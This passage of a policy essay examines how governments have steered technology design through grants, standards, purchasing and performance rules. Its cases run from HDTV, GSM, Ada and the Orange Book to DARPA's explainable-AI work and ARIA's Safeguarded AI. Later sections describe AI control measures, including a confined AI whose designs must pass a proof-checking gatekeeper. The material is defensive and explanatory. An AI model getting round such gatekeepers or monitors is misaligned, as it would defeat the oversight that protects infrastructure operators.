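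Language researchers thus changed direction within about two years, without any government paying them $4 million each. LLMs worked very well, the tools were easy to get, and companies were hiring. This suggests that AI researchers can move quickly towards a design that looks likely to work. It also shows how strong a pull a public programme would have to overcome to get them to work on something else.

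However, research topics are an imperfect guide to designs. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes a shift from making models larger to safety and control, systems that combine text with images or sound, and AI agents. A field's topics can become more varied in this way, and research on controlling AI can grow quickly, while nearly everyone keeps using the same kind of neural network.

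Similar wording can also be mistaken for similar research. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes an apparent loss of variety in health and life science papers after 2022. Leaving 105 stock phrases out of the comparison removed much of the apparent loss.

It is harder to show that companies caused the narrowing. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates go straight into industry, but academics would also have moved to neural networks once they worked better than the alternatives. Narrowing is also not always a mistake. In 2020 Klinger and colleagues worried that the field might be settling too early on a flawed design, and LLMs have since become far more capable than most researchers expected. However, greater capability does not settle their concern about safety and reliability.

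Klinger and colleagues saw a possible case for public support of neglected methods, but warned that governments might lack the information and the scale to provide it well. Zhou and colleagues found that countries were more likely to become strong in an AI topic if their researchers already worked on related ones. A government that wants research on an unfamiliar design may therefore have to build up expertise in related topics first.

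### Industries rather than designs

Juhász and colleagues review the wider evidence and are more positive about industrial policy than most economists used to be. Older studies, such as Beason and Weinstein's work on Japan, mostly looked for a link between support and growth. Newer ones take more care to separate the effect of a policy from the reasons for adopting it. They typically find that the policy moved money and workers in the intended direction, often with large effects many years later.

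Most of the newer studies examine one of three things: protection or subsidies for young industries, such as textiles and shipbuilding; very large research efforts, such as the space race; or support for particular regions, such as the factories the US government built during the Second World War. Juhász and colleagues argue that economists should spend less time on whether governments should practise industrial policy and more on how. They do not claim that these cases show it works in general.

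Nearly all of this evidence concerns industries and places rather than technical designs. If a subsidy helps a country build more ships, a study of shipbuilding will show an effect whether the ships run on oil or batteries. Designs are hard to distinguish even in the data on policies. One of the standard trade categories that Juhász and colleagues use combines clean electricity with fossil fuels, so they had to separate the two themselves. Li and Branstetter's study of Made in China 2025 similarly compared companies, not the technologies they chose.

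To test a government's choice of design, researchers would need two designs that do the same job, with public support for one of them in some places but not others. They would also have to follow both designs long enough to see whether engineers kept working on the supported one after the money stopped. The wartime study followed its technologies for 25 years after the contracts ended, but it compared whole fields, such as electronics, with one another.

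## Do standards, purchasing rules and performance requirements steer better than grants?

A grant pays people to work on a design, but nobody has to use the result. ICOT built logic machines that buyers ignored, and Eurotra's linguists wrote translation rules that hardly anyone adopted. Governments can also set the terms of use through standards, purchasing rules and performance requirements. These instruments can move a whole market, so a government's choice, good or bad, has a larger effect than it would with a grant.

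### Three routes to sharper television

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on high-definition television (HDTV) after the 1964 Tokyo Olympics. An HDTV picture has about twice as many lines as an ordinary one and holds far more information than an ordinary channel could then carry. NHK's system, MUSE, reduced the signal by sending only part of the picture at a time, and sent it in analogue form, as a continuously varying wave. In 1986 Japan asked other countries to accept its HDTV format as a world standard. European governments refused, largely to protect the electronics companies Philips and Thomson, and backed a rival analogue system called HD-MAC.

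The European Community tried to create a market for HD-MAC by law. A 1986 directive required broadcasting satellites to use the MAC family of standards, which was meant to lead viewers to HD-MAC. The directive did not cover telecommunications satellites, so in 1989 Rupert Murdoch's Sky could use one to reach British homes in the old format. Its MAC-based rival, BSB, had to wait for new chips, started a year later and soon merged with Sky. Curwen (1994), in *High‐definition Television*, complained that the Community had promoted national champions without consulting consumers or broadcasters.

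In 1992 the European Commission wanted 850 million ECU to help launch the new services. Britain objected, and in 1993 governments agreed on 228 million ECU for widescreen television in any format. The Community dropped HD-MAC in June 1993, after companies and governments had spent several hundred million ECU developing it.

Japan began daily MUSE broadcasts in 1991. Early sets cost millions of yen, and HDTV Magazine's *HDTV Origins* describes the market as very weak. A senior Japanese official suggested moving to digital in 1994 but withdrew the remark the next day, after manufacturers protested. NHK kept its analogue service going until 2007.

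Many Americans wanted to copy these programmes. The Cato Institute recalls that a parade of industry witnesses in 1989 urged the United States to match Japanese and European efforts. The US government offered no such subsidies. Its broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), instead ran a contest:

1. In 1987 the FCC opened an inquiry at the request of broadcasters, who feared cable television and wanted to keep unused frequencies away from mobile radio. More than 20 proposals followed.
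2. In 1990 it decided that the new signal must fit into one ordinary television channel, while stations continued the old service on another.
3. A laboratory paid for by the industry tested the remaining systems in 1991 and 1992.
4. In February 1993 an expert panel preferred the four digital systems to NHK's analogue entry, but found faults in all of them.
5. The digital competitors combined their designs that May, and the FCC adopted the resulting standard in December 1996.

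Digital HDTV had long seemed impractical. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 points, sent 30 times a second with 24 bits for each point, needs

1,920 × 1,080 × 30 × 24 ≈ 1.5 billion bits per second.

An American television channel can carry about 19 million bits per second, so engineers had to compress the high-definition signal nearly 80-fold. General Instrument didn't propose an all-digital system until June 1990. If the FCC had chosen a standard a year before that, it would almost certainly have chosen an analogue one.

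Curwen gave the FCC too little credit when he said the market had achieved what industrial policy could not. The FCC controlled the channels, set the technical limits and made the winning standard compulsory. But it left the method open until it had test results, and it let foreign companies compete. According to O'Reilly's *A Compressed History of HDTV*, the winning alliance included Philips and Thomson, the companies that HD-MAC was supposed to protect.

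The American route was slow and required public money. Full-power stations did not end analogue broadcasts until 2009, and Congress set aside up to $1.5 billion to help households buy converter boxes. It is also unclear whether the contest produced the best digital design, since most countries preferred DVB, which European broadcasters and manufacturers developed together after HD-MAC failed.

### Why GSM worked

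Europe had more success with mobile phones. In the early 1980s its countries had incompatible analogue networks, so a phone bought in one country often didn't work in another. In 1982 the association of European postal and telephone authorities set up a group to design a common system, GSM. Haug (2007), in *The Road To GSM*, recalls good reasons to expect failure, since the association covered 26 countries that seldom agreed unanimously and its members often ignored its voluntary standards.

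The group initially left open whether the system should be analogue or digital. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* records that the group chose the main radio techniques in 1987, after evaluating prototypes in 1986. The chosen design was digital and split each radio channel into eight time slots, so eight callers could take turns many times a second. France and Germany had favoured a different version that their own manufacturers were developing, but they accepted the group's choice within months.

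In September 1987, 15 operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to build GSM networks. They promised to use the common standard and to open the networks in 1991, according to Ericsson's *All agreed*. These promises gave manufacturers an assured market and a deadline. The European Community also reserved radio frequencies. Hillebrand's *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (2007) reports that operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988 and that commercial service began in 1992. By 1995 GSM had more than 10 million subscribers, according to Ericsson's *GSM changes everything*.

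GSM differed from HD-MAC mainly because its promises came from buyers. Most of its designers worked for operators that would have to buy the equipment. *Operators’ cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007) notes that the operators were generally state-owned monopolies that also acted as regulators, so they could commit a whole country. HD-MAC suited manufacturers, but broadcasters had to pay for new equipment and had little reason to want it. GSM also gave customers an obvious benefit, a phone that worked abroad, while an HDTV viewer had to buy a very expensive set before there was much to watch. Control over operators was not enough, as China found when it imposed TD-SCDMA on a company that could see its rivals were better supplied.

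Timing also mattered. Europe chose GSM's radio design after testing digital prototypes, but committed to analogue HDTV before anyone had shown whether digital television could work.

Mobile phones would have gone digital without European governments, as they did in the United States, but American operators split between several incompatible systems. The common standard is therefore what European governments deserve most credit for. It was a good choice for well over a decade. Other radio techniques eventually replaced its time slots, and a rival American method that used frequencies more efficiently became the basis of 3G.

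### A programming language by order

Governments can also steer technology as customers. In the 1970s US military programmers used at least 450 programming languages and dialects, and often only a system's original developer could maintain it. The Defense Department held a design competition for a common language, and a team based in France won in 1979 with the design that became Ada.

Ada catches many mistakes before a program runs. For example, a programmer can define heights in feet and heights in metres as different types of number, and code that adds one to the other will not compile. Ada also checks a running program for errors such as reading past the end of a list. C, which became its main rival, does neither automatically.

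The US Department of Defense required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and for most of its other software in 1987. Projects that wanted to use another language were supposed to request a waiver. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), an expert committee's review requested by the department, found that many projects ignored this rule. The armed services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992. Yet in 1994 Ada made up 33 per cent of the mission-critical code written in conventional high-level languages, and C made up 22 per cent although it had never been on the approved list. According to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), no senior official had cracked down on developers who broke the rule.

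Meanwhile, commercial software grew until the department was a much smaller part of the market. Early Ada compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, were slow, unreliable and expensive. Only six of the 53 leading American computer science departments taught the language. In a sample of job advertisements from 1996, fewer than 3 per cent of references to programming languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23 per cent each for C and its extension C++. Most commercial products came with ready-made connections for C programs, so each new product made Ada less convenient.

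The committee recommended keeping the requirement for weapons and similar systems, dropping it elsewhere, and spending about $15 million a year on Ada's tools. If the department would not spend the money, the committee advised dropping the requirement altogether. In April 1997 Paige ended the requirement for all software and told the services to choose languages on engineering grounds (*Use of the Ada Programming Language*, 1997).

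Ada was probably a good choice for weapons. The National Research Council judged it technically superior to C, C++ and Java for critical systems that must respond within strict time limits. But the council lacked good data on project outcomes, and its committee included representatives of two companies selling Ada products. The Defense Department already had 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons systems, and engineers still use the language in aircraft, air traffic control and railway signalling. In the 2020s, US agencies began urging all software makers to adopt languages that prevent the memory errors common in C. The department had been right to want that protection, but most programmers who now seek it have turned to newer languages such as Rust.

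### Ratings for secure computers

The Defense Department also wanted computers that could hold secrets at several classification levels without leaking them. After research projects in the 1970s produced few usable systems, it decided to rate commercial products and reward the secure ones by buying them. Its 1983 rating criteria became known as the Orange Book.

Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, lists every evaluation from 1984 to 1998. The numbers include repeat evaluations of the same product:

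| Rating | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who can see their files; C2 also keeps records of activity | 33 |
| B1 | The computer labels information by secrecy and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | The same controls, with a more carefully structured design | 11 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design obeys the security rules | 4 |

On a B1 computer, a user with "secret" clearance cannot open a top-secret file, and that user's program cannot copy secret text into an unclassified file, even by accident. Officials believed that banks and other businesses would want these controls too, so they expected companies to start at C2 and work upwards.

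Business demand for high-security computers was weak. Banks worried more about someone altering their data than reading it, and they had no elaborate system of clearances. Government demand was weak too. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes a developer who saw agencies ask for strong security and then weaken the requirement. SCOMP, the first computer to reach the A1 security rating, sold fewer than 30 units.

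Low sales kept prices high, which discouraged other customers from buying. If meeting the requirements costs a company $30 million, it has to charge each of 30 customers an extra $1 million, but would have to charge each of 3,000 only $10,000. Evaluation also took years. Digital Equipment Corporation conceived an A1 system in 1981 and started full customer trials in late 1989. By then its hardware was slow, and customers were replacing shared computers with individual workstations. Lipner, who managed the project, cancelled it in 1990.

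Even the top rating, A1, required proof only of the design, so the program itself could still contain mistakes. The requirement stopped there because proving a program correct was so slow. Specialists could prove only about two to six lines a day. At four lines a day, one specialist would need 2,500 working days, or roughly ten years, for SCOMP's core of about 10,000 lines.

The lower ratings were easier to reach but hard to interpret. Lipner quotes an evaluator who defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding as many weaknesses in rated products as in unrated ones. Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating, but as of 1996 the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and a disabled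 floppy drive.

The policy had some success with the lower ratings. In 1987 the government told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, and most large suppliers obtained the rating. Individual file permissions and activity records are now standard, though Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway.

A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014. The stricter controls also survived in SELinux, which the National Security Agency released as free software in 2000. Lipner saw little sign that SELinux was widely used, but Google had by then built it into Android. That put a form of the Orange Book's label-based controls on billions of phones, without customers having to ask for them or pay separately.

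### Limits that brought in the catalytic converter

A catalytic converter uses precious metals in a car's exhaust pipe to help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer working in the United States, developed one in the 1950s. Carmakers had little reason to fit it, because drivers would be paying for other people's cleaner air. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring to keep clean technologies off the market, and they settled the case that year, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Air Quality*.

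The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976, but let companies use any technology to get there. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls this "technology forcing", which means the government sets a limit that experiments suggest is possible but that no widely sold product can yet meet. General Motors warned Congress in 1972 that fitting catalytic converters to all its cars might stop production completely.

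In 1977 Congress postponed the full limits to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides, but the interim limits for 1975 had already been strict enough to change the industry. No new American car had a catalytic converter in 1974, and more than 80 per cent did a year later. Honda met the limits with an engine that burned its fuel more completely and needed no converter, which shows that the law left the choice of design to manufacturers.

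The limits worked mainly because anyone with the right equipment could measure the result. A laboratory runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of driving and collects the exhaust. If a car emits 33 grams of carbon monoxide over 11 miles, its rate is

33 / 11 = 3 grams per mile,

which meets the final limit of 3.4. The real test makes further adjustments for cold and warm starts, but the answer is still a number that a company and a regulator can both check.

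Regulators had several other powers to enforce that number. A company could not sell a model without a certificate showing that the model had passed, and the law allowed fines of up to $10,000 per car. Regulators could also test cars already on the road and order a recall. Suppliers such as Engelhard and Corning stood to make money from converters, so officials did not depend entirely on carmakers for information about what was possible.

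Officials still had to know something about the likely solution. Lead in petrol ruins catalysts, so the government made unleaded petrol available in time for the 1975 models. The limit did not specify a technology, but it would have been much harder to meet without this help for catalysts.

Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compare the limits with a 1970 rule meant to bring in airbags. That rule applied to the same carmakers and also had a measurable test, the injuries to a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. But General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then gave up, and airbags did not become common until the end of the 1980s. An earlier study by David Gerard and Lester Lave blamed weak enforcement, because the safety regulator could postpone its own deadlines more easily than the environmental regulator could. A performance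 requirement therefore needs a deadline that companies believe as well as a good measure.

There is strong evidence that the state caused the switch to catalysts. European governments generally waited for such devices to succeed in the United States before requiring them, and European cars got catalysts years later. Patents are weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues found that inventors filed more emission-control patents when limits tightened in the 1970s and 1990s, but found no significant link between patents and the cost of complying. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes how the research, once started, continued on its own, with engineers going well beyond the first converters to add sensors and computers that controlled the engine.

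By 2006 new cars in good condition emitted 95 to 99 per cent less of the regulated pollutants than 1967 models. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 90 per cent cuts added $746 to the cost of each car, which was modest given the improvement in public health.

Performance rules steer only what they measure. These limits did not cover carbon dioxide, so they made the petrol engine cleaner without encouraging a replacement less harmful to the climate. Companies can also design for the test, as makers of heavy diesel engines did in the 1990s and Volkswagen did later, using software that kept emissions low in the laboratory and let them rise on the road. Rules can also demand too much. In 1990 California required carmakers to sell zero-emission cars, which the National Academies call overreach because the state had to scale the rule back when companies could not make such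 cars at a reasonable price. Electric cars became good enough only after two more decades of work on batteries.

### Matching the instrument to the knowledge

Standards, purchasing rules and performance requirements steered technology more strongly than grants did when engineers had already shown that a solution could work. GSM's designers had prototypes, and American regulators knew that catalysts could clean exhaust. The backers of HD-MAC and the Orange Book committed themselves before they knew whether customers would want the result. Grants suit an earlier stage, because a government can fund several ideas and drop the failures without making everyone else change course.

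The effect of a purchasing rule also depends on the government's share of the market. The US Navy could shape reactor design in the 1950s because it was the first large customer. The Defense Department had much less influence over software by the 1990s, when suppliers could earn more from other customers. A performance rule avoids this problem by covering every sale, but it needs a measure such as grams per mile, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can measure an AI system's interpretability that way.

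| Instrument | What the state must know | How it can fail | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Which people and ideas deserve a chance | Nobody uses the results | CIFAR's support for neural networks | Eurotra |
| Consortia | Which problems competing companies share | Members build something customers don't want | Japan's VLSI project | Japan's Fifth Generation project |
| Standards | Which design is ready, and whether those who must pay for it want it | The design is out of date before it spreads | GSM | HD-MAC |
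| Purchasing | Which quality it needs, what that costs and how much suppliers depend on its orders | Officials waive the rule, or suppliers follow larger markets | Ada in weapons systems | The Orange Book's A1 rating |
| Performance rules | What to measure, and roughly what engineers can achieve by the deadline | Companies design for the test, or the government backs down | US car emission limits | The US airbag rule of 1970 |

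## What happened when governments paid for more interpretable or verifiable AI?

DARPA began paying for research on explainable AI in 2017, and Britain's research agency ARIA began paying for mathematical safety guarantees in 2024. Both agencies relied on grants and let researchers work with neural networks, as most did. Researchers learned a good deal from these programmes about what explanations and proofs can do, but companies kept building the leading AI systems in much the same way.

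### A plan for explainable AI

By 2016 neural networks had become the best method for many tasks, but even their developers could seldom say why a network had made a particular decision. DARPA wanted analysts and soldiers to know when they could rely on such systems, so it planned the Explainable AI programme, or XAI. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, offered possible applicants three ways to make machine learning easier to explain:

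- Deep explanation changes how developers build or train a neural network, so that people can make more sense of its internal features. It can also mean training a second network to produce explanations.
- Interpretable models learn from data but have a structure people can follow, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
- Model induction treats the finished system as a sealed box. Researchers vary the inputs, watch how the outputs change and fit a simpler model that behaves in a similar way.

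Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan application. A researcher using model induction might raise the applicant's income step by step, then lower the debts, and find that the decision changes only with income. The bank then knows that the network responded to income, but not how it reached the decision.

Gunning, who managed the programme, also showed a chart that compared learning methods by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was shown as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, as the reverse. DARPA labelled the chart "notional", meaning it illustrated an idea and did not plot measurements. The agency hoped to make methods more explainable while keeping most of their accuracy, so later developers could choose the balance that suited their task.

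Eleven teams started building systems in May 2017. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Gunning had expected each team to cost between $0.8 million and $2 million a year. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, put its four-year contract at nearly $8 million, or almost $2 million a year. DARPA's budgets for the programme in 2018 and 2019 and its request for 2020 came to about $62 million, roughly 6 per cent of what Strategic Computing had cost, without adjusting for inflation.

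### Testing explanations on people

DARPA's earlier speech recognition teams could score a software change in an afternoon by counting wrong words, but XAI had no such score. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, concede that an automatic measure would be convenient but argue that an explanation has to be judged by whether it helps its users. Teams therefore had to recruit people and give them a task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. They measured users' satisfaction, how well users could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. In the 2016 plan, helping users correct the system's mistakes counted only as "extra credit".

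The teams' studies eventually involved about 12,700 people, according to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation from July 2021. About 10,800 of them worked through the experiments on their own, many online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough, and helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Reading an explanation also took effort, which could make performance worse.

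An easy task can hide any benefit from explanations, as an experiment with images of breast cancer cells shows. Participants with no training in molecular biology sorted the cells into four types. After a short learning period they did almost as well as the neural network, so the explanations brought no improvement, according to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021).

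Charles River's team got a clearer benefit with the video game StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one over to an AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations helped players score more points and understand when the AI would do well. It found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. An earlier version of the experiment had failed because the AI's behaviour was too complicated for a non-expert to learn in about an hour.

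The same team got a more troubling result with Amidar, a 1980s arcade game. Its AI usually finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but the explanations for its moves made no sense. The researchers suspected their explanation software until they made small changes to the game. When they removed enemies or moved the player elsewhere on the board, the AI's score collapsed. It had learned good moves for familiar situations, but no general rule that the software could have found.

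Explanations can therefore help people find faults, but users may also like an explanation that is incomplete or wrong, so their approval is much weaker evidence of an explanation's value than better decisions are. These results also mean that an explanation's quality depends on the user and the task as well as the AI system, which makes it hard for a regulator to set a single limit like the one for carbon monoxide.

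### Did readable designs become an afterthought?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that DARPA's programme brought after-the-fact explanation into the mainstream, while designs that were interpretable from the start became "somewhat of an afterthought". Gunning and Aha's descriptions of the 11 teams allow a rough check. Sorting them takes some judgement, because several combined different methods:

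| Main approach | Teams | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | UCLA, University of Texas at Dallas | Dallas's models combined logic with probability |
| A mixture | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State, PARC, SRI | Carnegie Mellon worked on readable decision methods and on explaining sealed-box ones |
| After the fact | Charles River Analytics, Raytheon BBN, Rutgers, Texas A&M | Rutgers picked out the training examples that best explained a decision |

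The criticism is unfair to DARPA's plan, which made interpretable models one of its three strategies, but fairer to the work that followed. Only two teams made a readable design their main approach, and both combined it with neural networks. The UCLA team represented a scene as a graph of objects, causes and actions, but used neural networks to extract features from the video. Its leader, Song-Chun Zhu, later founded BIGAI in Beijing.

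DARPA's choice of tasks probably contributed. Teams worked on images, video, text and simulated missions, and neural networks were already well ahead on most of these. A contest on loan applications or medical records might have given simpler models a better chance.

After-the-fact explanation methods would have spread without DARPA, though perhaps more slowly. LIME, one of the best-known, appeared in 2016, before the XAI teams had started work. That year the European Union also adopted a data protection law that many people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A company could apply these methods to the neural network it already had, whereas an interpretable design meant starting again.

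The explanations were often poor. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explainable systems by Robert Hoffman, who had led XAI's psychology team. The review found that most of the systems gave shallow explanations, and that few let users explore and adapt the system, even though doing so helped understanding most.

Some of the methods improved the neural networks they explained. A Berkeley technique checked whether a network was using the right parts of an image, and raised its accuracy from 82.3 to 85 per cent at telling similar birds apart. Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding networks that an attacker had secretly trained to make mistakes. XAI helped turn explanation into a large research field at a modest cost, but most researchers in that field studied neural networks and did not try to replace them.

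### The third wave

In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion to develop a "third wave" of AI (DARPA 2018). By DARPA's account, the first wave had used hand-written rules and the second had learned statistical patterns from data. Second-wave systems needed large amounts of good training data, adapted badly to new situations, offered few performance guarantees and could not explain their results. DARPA wanted the third wave to understand context and adapt to the unexpected.

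DARPA spread the campaign's $2 billion across about 80 programmes, both existing and new. An equal split would have given each about $25 million. More than 20 of the programmes were trying to go beyond second-wave methods, while over 60 others used AI for purposes such as finding security flaws in software. The agency also offered small awards that gave researchers 18 months to show whether a new idea was feasible.

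Companies then solved part of the problem by developing second-wave AI much further. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* described collecting, labelling and checking training data as prohibitively expensive. LLMs learn mostly from ordinary text, which nobody has to label. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its instructions. Later models needed no examples for many tasks, and could handle much of the everyday context that DARPA had expected to require a new kind of AI.

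LLMs therefore reduced two of the faults on DARPA's list, the dependence on labelled data and the inability to adapt. They did much less about the other two, the lack of guarantees and of reliable explanations. DARPA now lists AI Next as complete. Some of its work on security and efficient hardware may still have been useful, because it did not depend on a third wave. But the strongest AI systems of 2026 build on second-wave methods, so the campaign did not change the field's direction.

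### Software that resisted attack

Formal verification provides a different kind of assurance from an explanation. Engineers specify exactly what a program must or must not do, then prove mathematically that the code meets that specification. In the 1980s, proofs about code were too expensive for even the Orange Book's highest rating to require, so it required proofs only about the design. DARPA's HACMS programme of the 2010s, led by Kathleen Fisher, proved properties of the code itself and tested that code on real vehicles.

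One of its main components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. It keeps programs apart, so an attacker who takes over the camera software, for example, cannot reach the flight controls. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter.

This is strong evidence that verified software can work outside a laboratory. But seL4 is small, and its developers still needed about 20 person-years to prove some 8,700 lines of code. With 250 working days in a year, that is

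8,700 / (20 × 250) ≈ 1.7 lines per person per day.

HACMS researchers could also state exactly what the software had to do, such as prevent one program from reading another's memory. Nobody has an equally precise definition of good medical advice. HACMS also verified code that people had written, not the numbers that a neural network learns from data.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA wanted to combine such proofs with powerful AI. Its Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 under the programme director David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The original design worked roughly as follows:

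1. People write a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, and specify what counts as safe.
2. A powerful AI, confined to a secure facility, designs a narrower system for one job, such as balancing the grid.
3. The AI also produces a certificate, which is a mathematical argument that the narrower system meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program called a gatekeeper checks the certificate, and operators use the system only if it passes.

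A specification might limit how much risk the new system could add:

chance of a blackout with the system ≤ chance of a blackout without it + 0.001.

The method relies on some answers being much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, the powerful AI could do the searching while people trusted only the checker. Nobody had to understand how the AI worked, so the programme aimed to control its results without making it interpretable.

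The guarantee would hold only within the mathematical model. If the model left out the effect of a heatwave on power lines, even a perfect proof would not cover that effect. The designers also wanted to monitor the real system so operators would notice when it stopped behaving as the model predicted.

### The competition that ARIA stopped

ARIA planned to spend £18 million, almost a third of the budget, on one organisation that would develop the machine learning for this process. It first paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. In June it published the call for the main award, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), which was also open to other applicants. The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, with strict security and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate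 non-profit to do it. Applicants could use up to 40 of their 50 pages to answer questions about how they would run the organisation.

In the call, ARIA also asked applicants how far their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected when he designed the programme. He now thought that general models would soon gain many of the abilities the specialised team was meant to develop. He told a colleague that he would probably reject every applicant, and ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't stop at once. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists this part of the programme as cancelled.

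Nora Ammann, who has since become programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. ARIA moved the £18 million into free, open tools for formal verification, for large numbers of AI agents to use under human supervision. Ammann argues that AI can now write software far faster than people can check it. For example, a version of Anthropic's Claude rebuilt, without help, a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job that might have taken an engineer two to 17 weeks.

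ARIA will begin with cybersecurity, where HACMS had already shown that verified software could resist attack. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Later projects may cover energy networks, medical devices and scientific models.

The political aim also changed. ARIA had hoped to build international agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and wants to make society more resilient by protecting the systems it depends on. That could be valuable, but it would require much less of the companies that build the most powerful AI.

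### A failed bet or a well-managed one?

Part of the programme failed by the standard of its first plan. In early 2024 ARIA thought safe AI needed a specialised research organisation, but it abandoned the idea less than two years later. Applicants had spent months on proposals that ARIA did not judge. Britain also lost the chance to create a non-profit laboratory that could have developed this approach independently of the large AI companies. The new plan relies on those companies' models, and Ammann lists as an open question whether the models will remain reliable and steerable through 2030.

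But ARIA stopped before it had paid the £18 million, and put the money into tools that should become more useful as general models improve. By the test Juhász and colleagues propose, this is good management, because ARIA withdrew support from a weak project before the project had staff and customers to defend it. China's computing experts made a similar decision in 1990 when they gave up on Prolog machines.

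The second reading is more convincing. General models have since become much better at writing software and formal proofs, so a small specialised team would have struggled to stay ahead of them. But the reasons given for the decision come from ARIA's own staff, and the cancelled laboratory might have found a safer way to train general models even if it could not match their abilities. It is too early to say whether the new tools will work, because the programme runs until the end of 2027.

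### Working with LLMs or around them

In 2026 DARPA started two programmes that treat LLMs very differently. The first, CLARA, seeks an alternative to the usual industry practice of attaching separate reasoning software to an LLM or similar system. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) criticises this practice for giving only weak assurance. CLARA's researchers are to build machine learning and logical reasoning into one system from the start, a form of neuro-symbolic AI. DARPA wants people to be able to follow the logical steps behind each answer.

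For example, a neural network might estimate from a scan how likely a patient is to have a tumour, while written rules specify which drugs are unsafe together. A doctor could trace a recommendation back to the estimate and rules it was based on. But the estimate could still be wrong, and the doctor might not be able to see why, so the rules would make only part of the system understandable.

DARPA offers up to $2 million for each project, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. That is less than the €3 million that each team can get in the first stage of SPRIND's challenge, and far too little to train a rival to the leading LLMs, but it may be enough to show whether the method works on planning, medical or supply problems. The teams must compare their systems with the best existing ones and write software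 that works with the other teams' software, which should help DARPA spot weak ideas early. The work lasts 15 months, with an optional nine more, and DARPA (2026) set 22 June as the expected start date.

AI Forge, the second programme, keeps the LLM approach and aims to make it safer. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation and works closely with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists interpretability, control and resistance to attack as its three research areas. For control, the agency wants strong evidence that today's models stay within set limits, and methods for keeping people in charge of more capable ones.

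University teams will lead the research, and AI companies will supply models, computing power and expertise. Officials from more than 15 military and intelligence bodies helped choose 15 research problems, and DARPA plans to review the list every six months. The announcement gave no budget. DARPA asked universities what they could contribute and reports nearly 130 responses.

This arrangement gives academics access to large models that they could not afford to build, and companies can use the results without changing their models' basic design. XAI's after-the-fact methods spread partly because they, too, required no redesign. The arrangement also gives companies a say in which problems universities study, and companies have little reason to favour research that would make their own models obsolete.

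## What are governments now being asked to do about AI design?

DARPA and ARIA paid researchers to work on safer AI but left companies free to build what they liked. Think tanks and scientists now want governments to do more. Some favour a particular design, and others favour a property such as interpretability. Their proposals include grants, government purchasing, reporting rules and public computing resources. Many draw on an older idea that societies should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

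### The order in which technologies arrive

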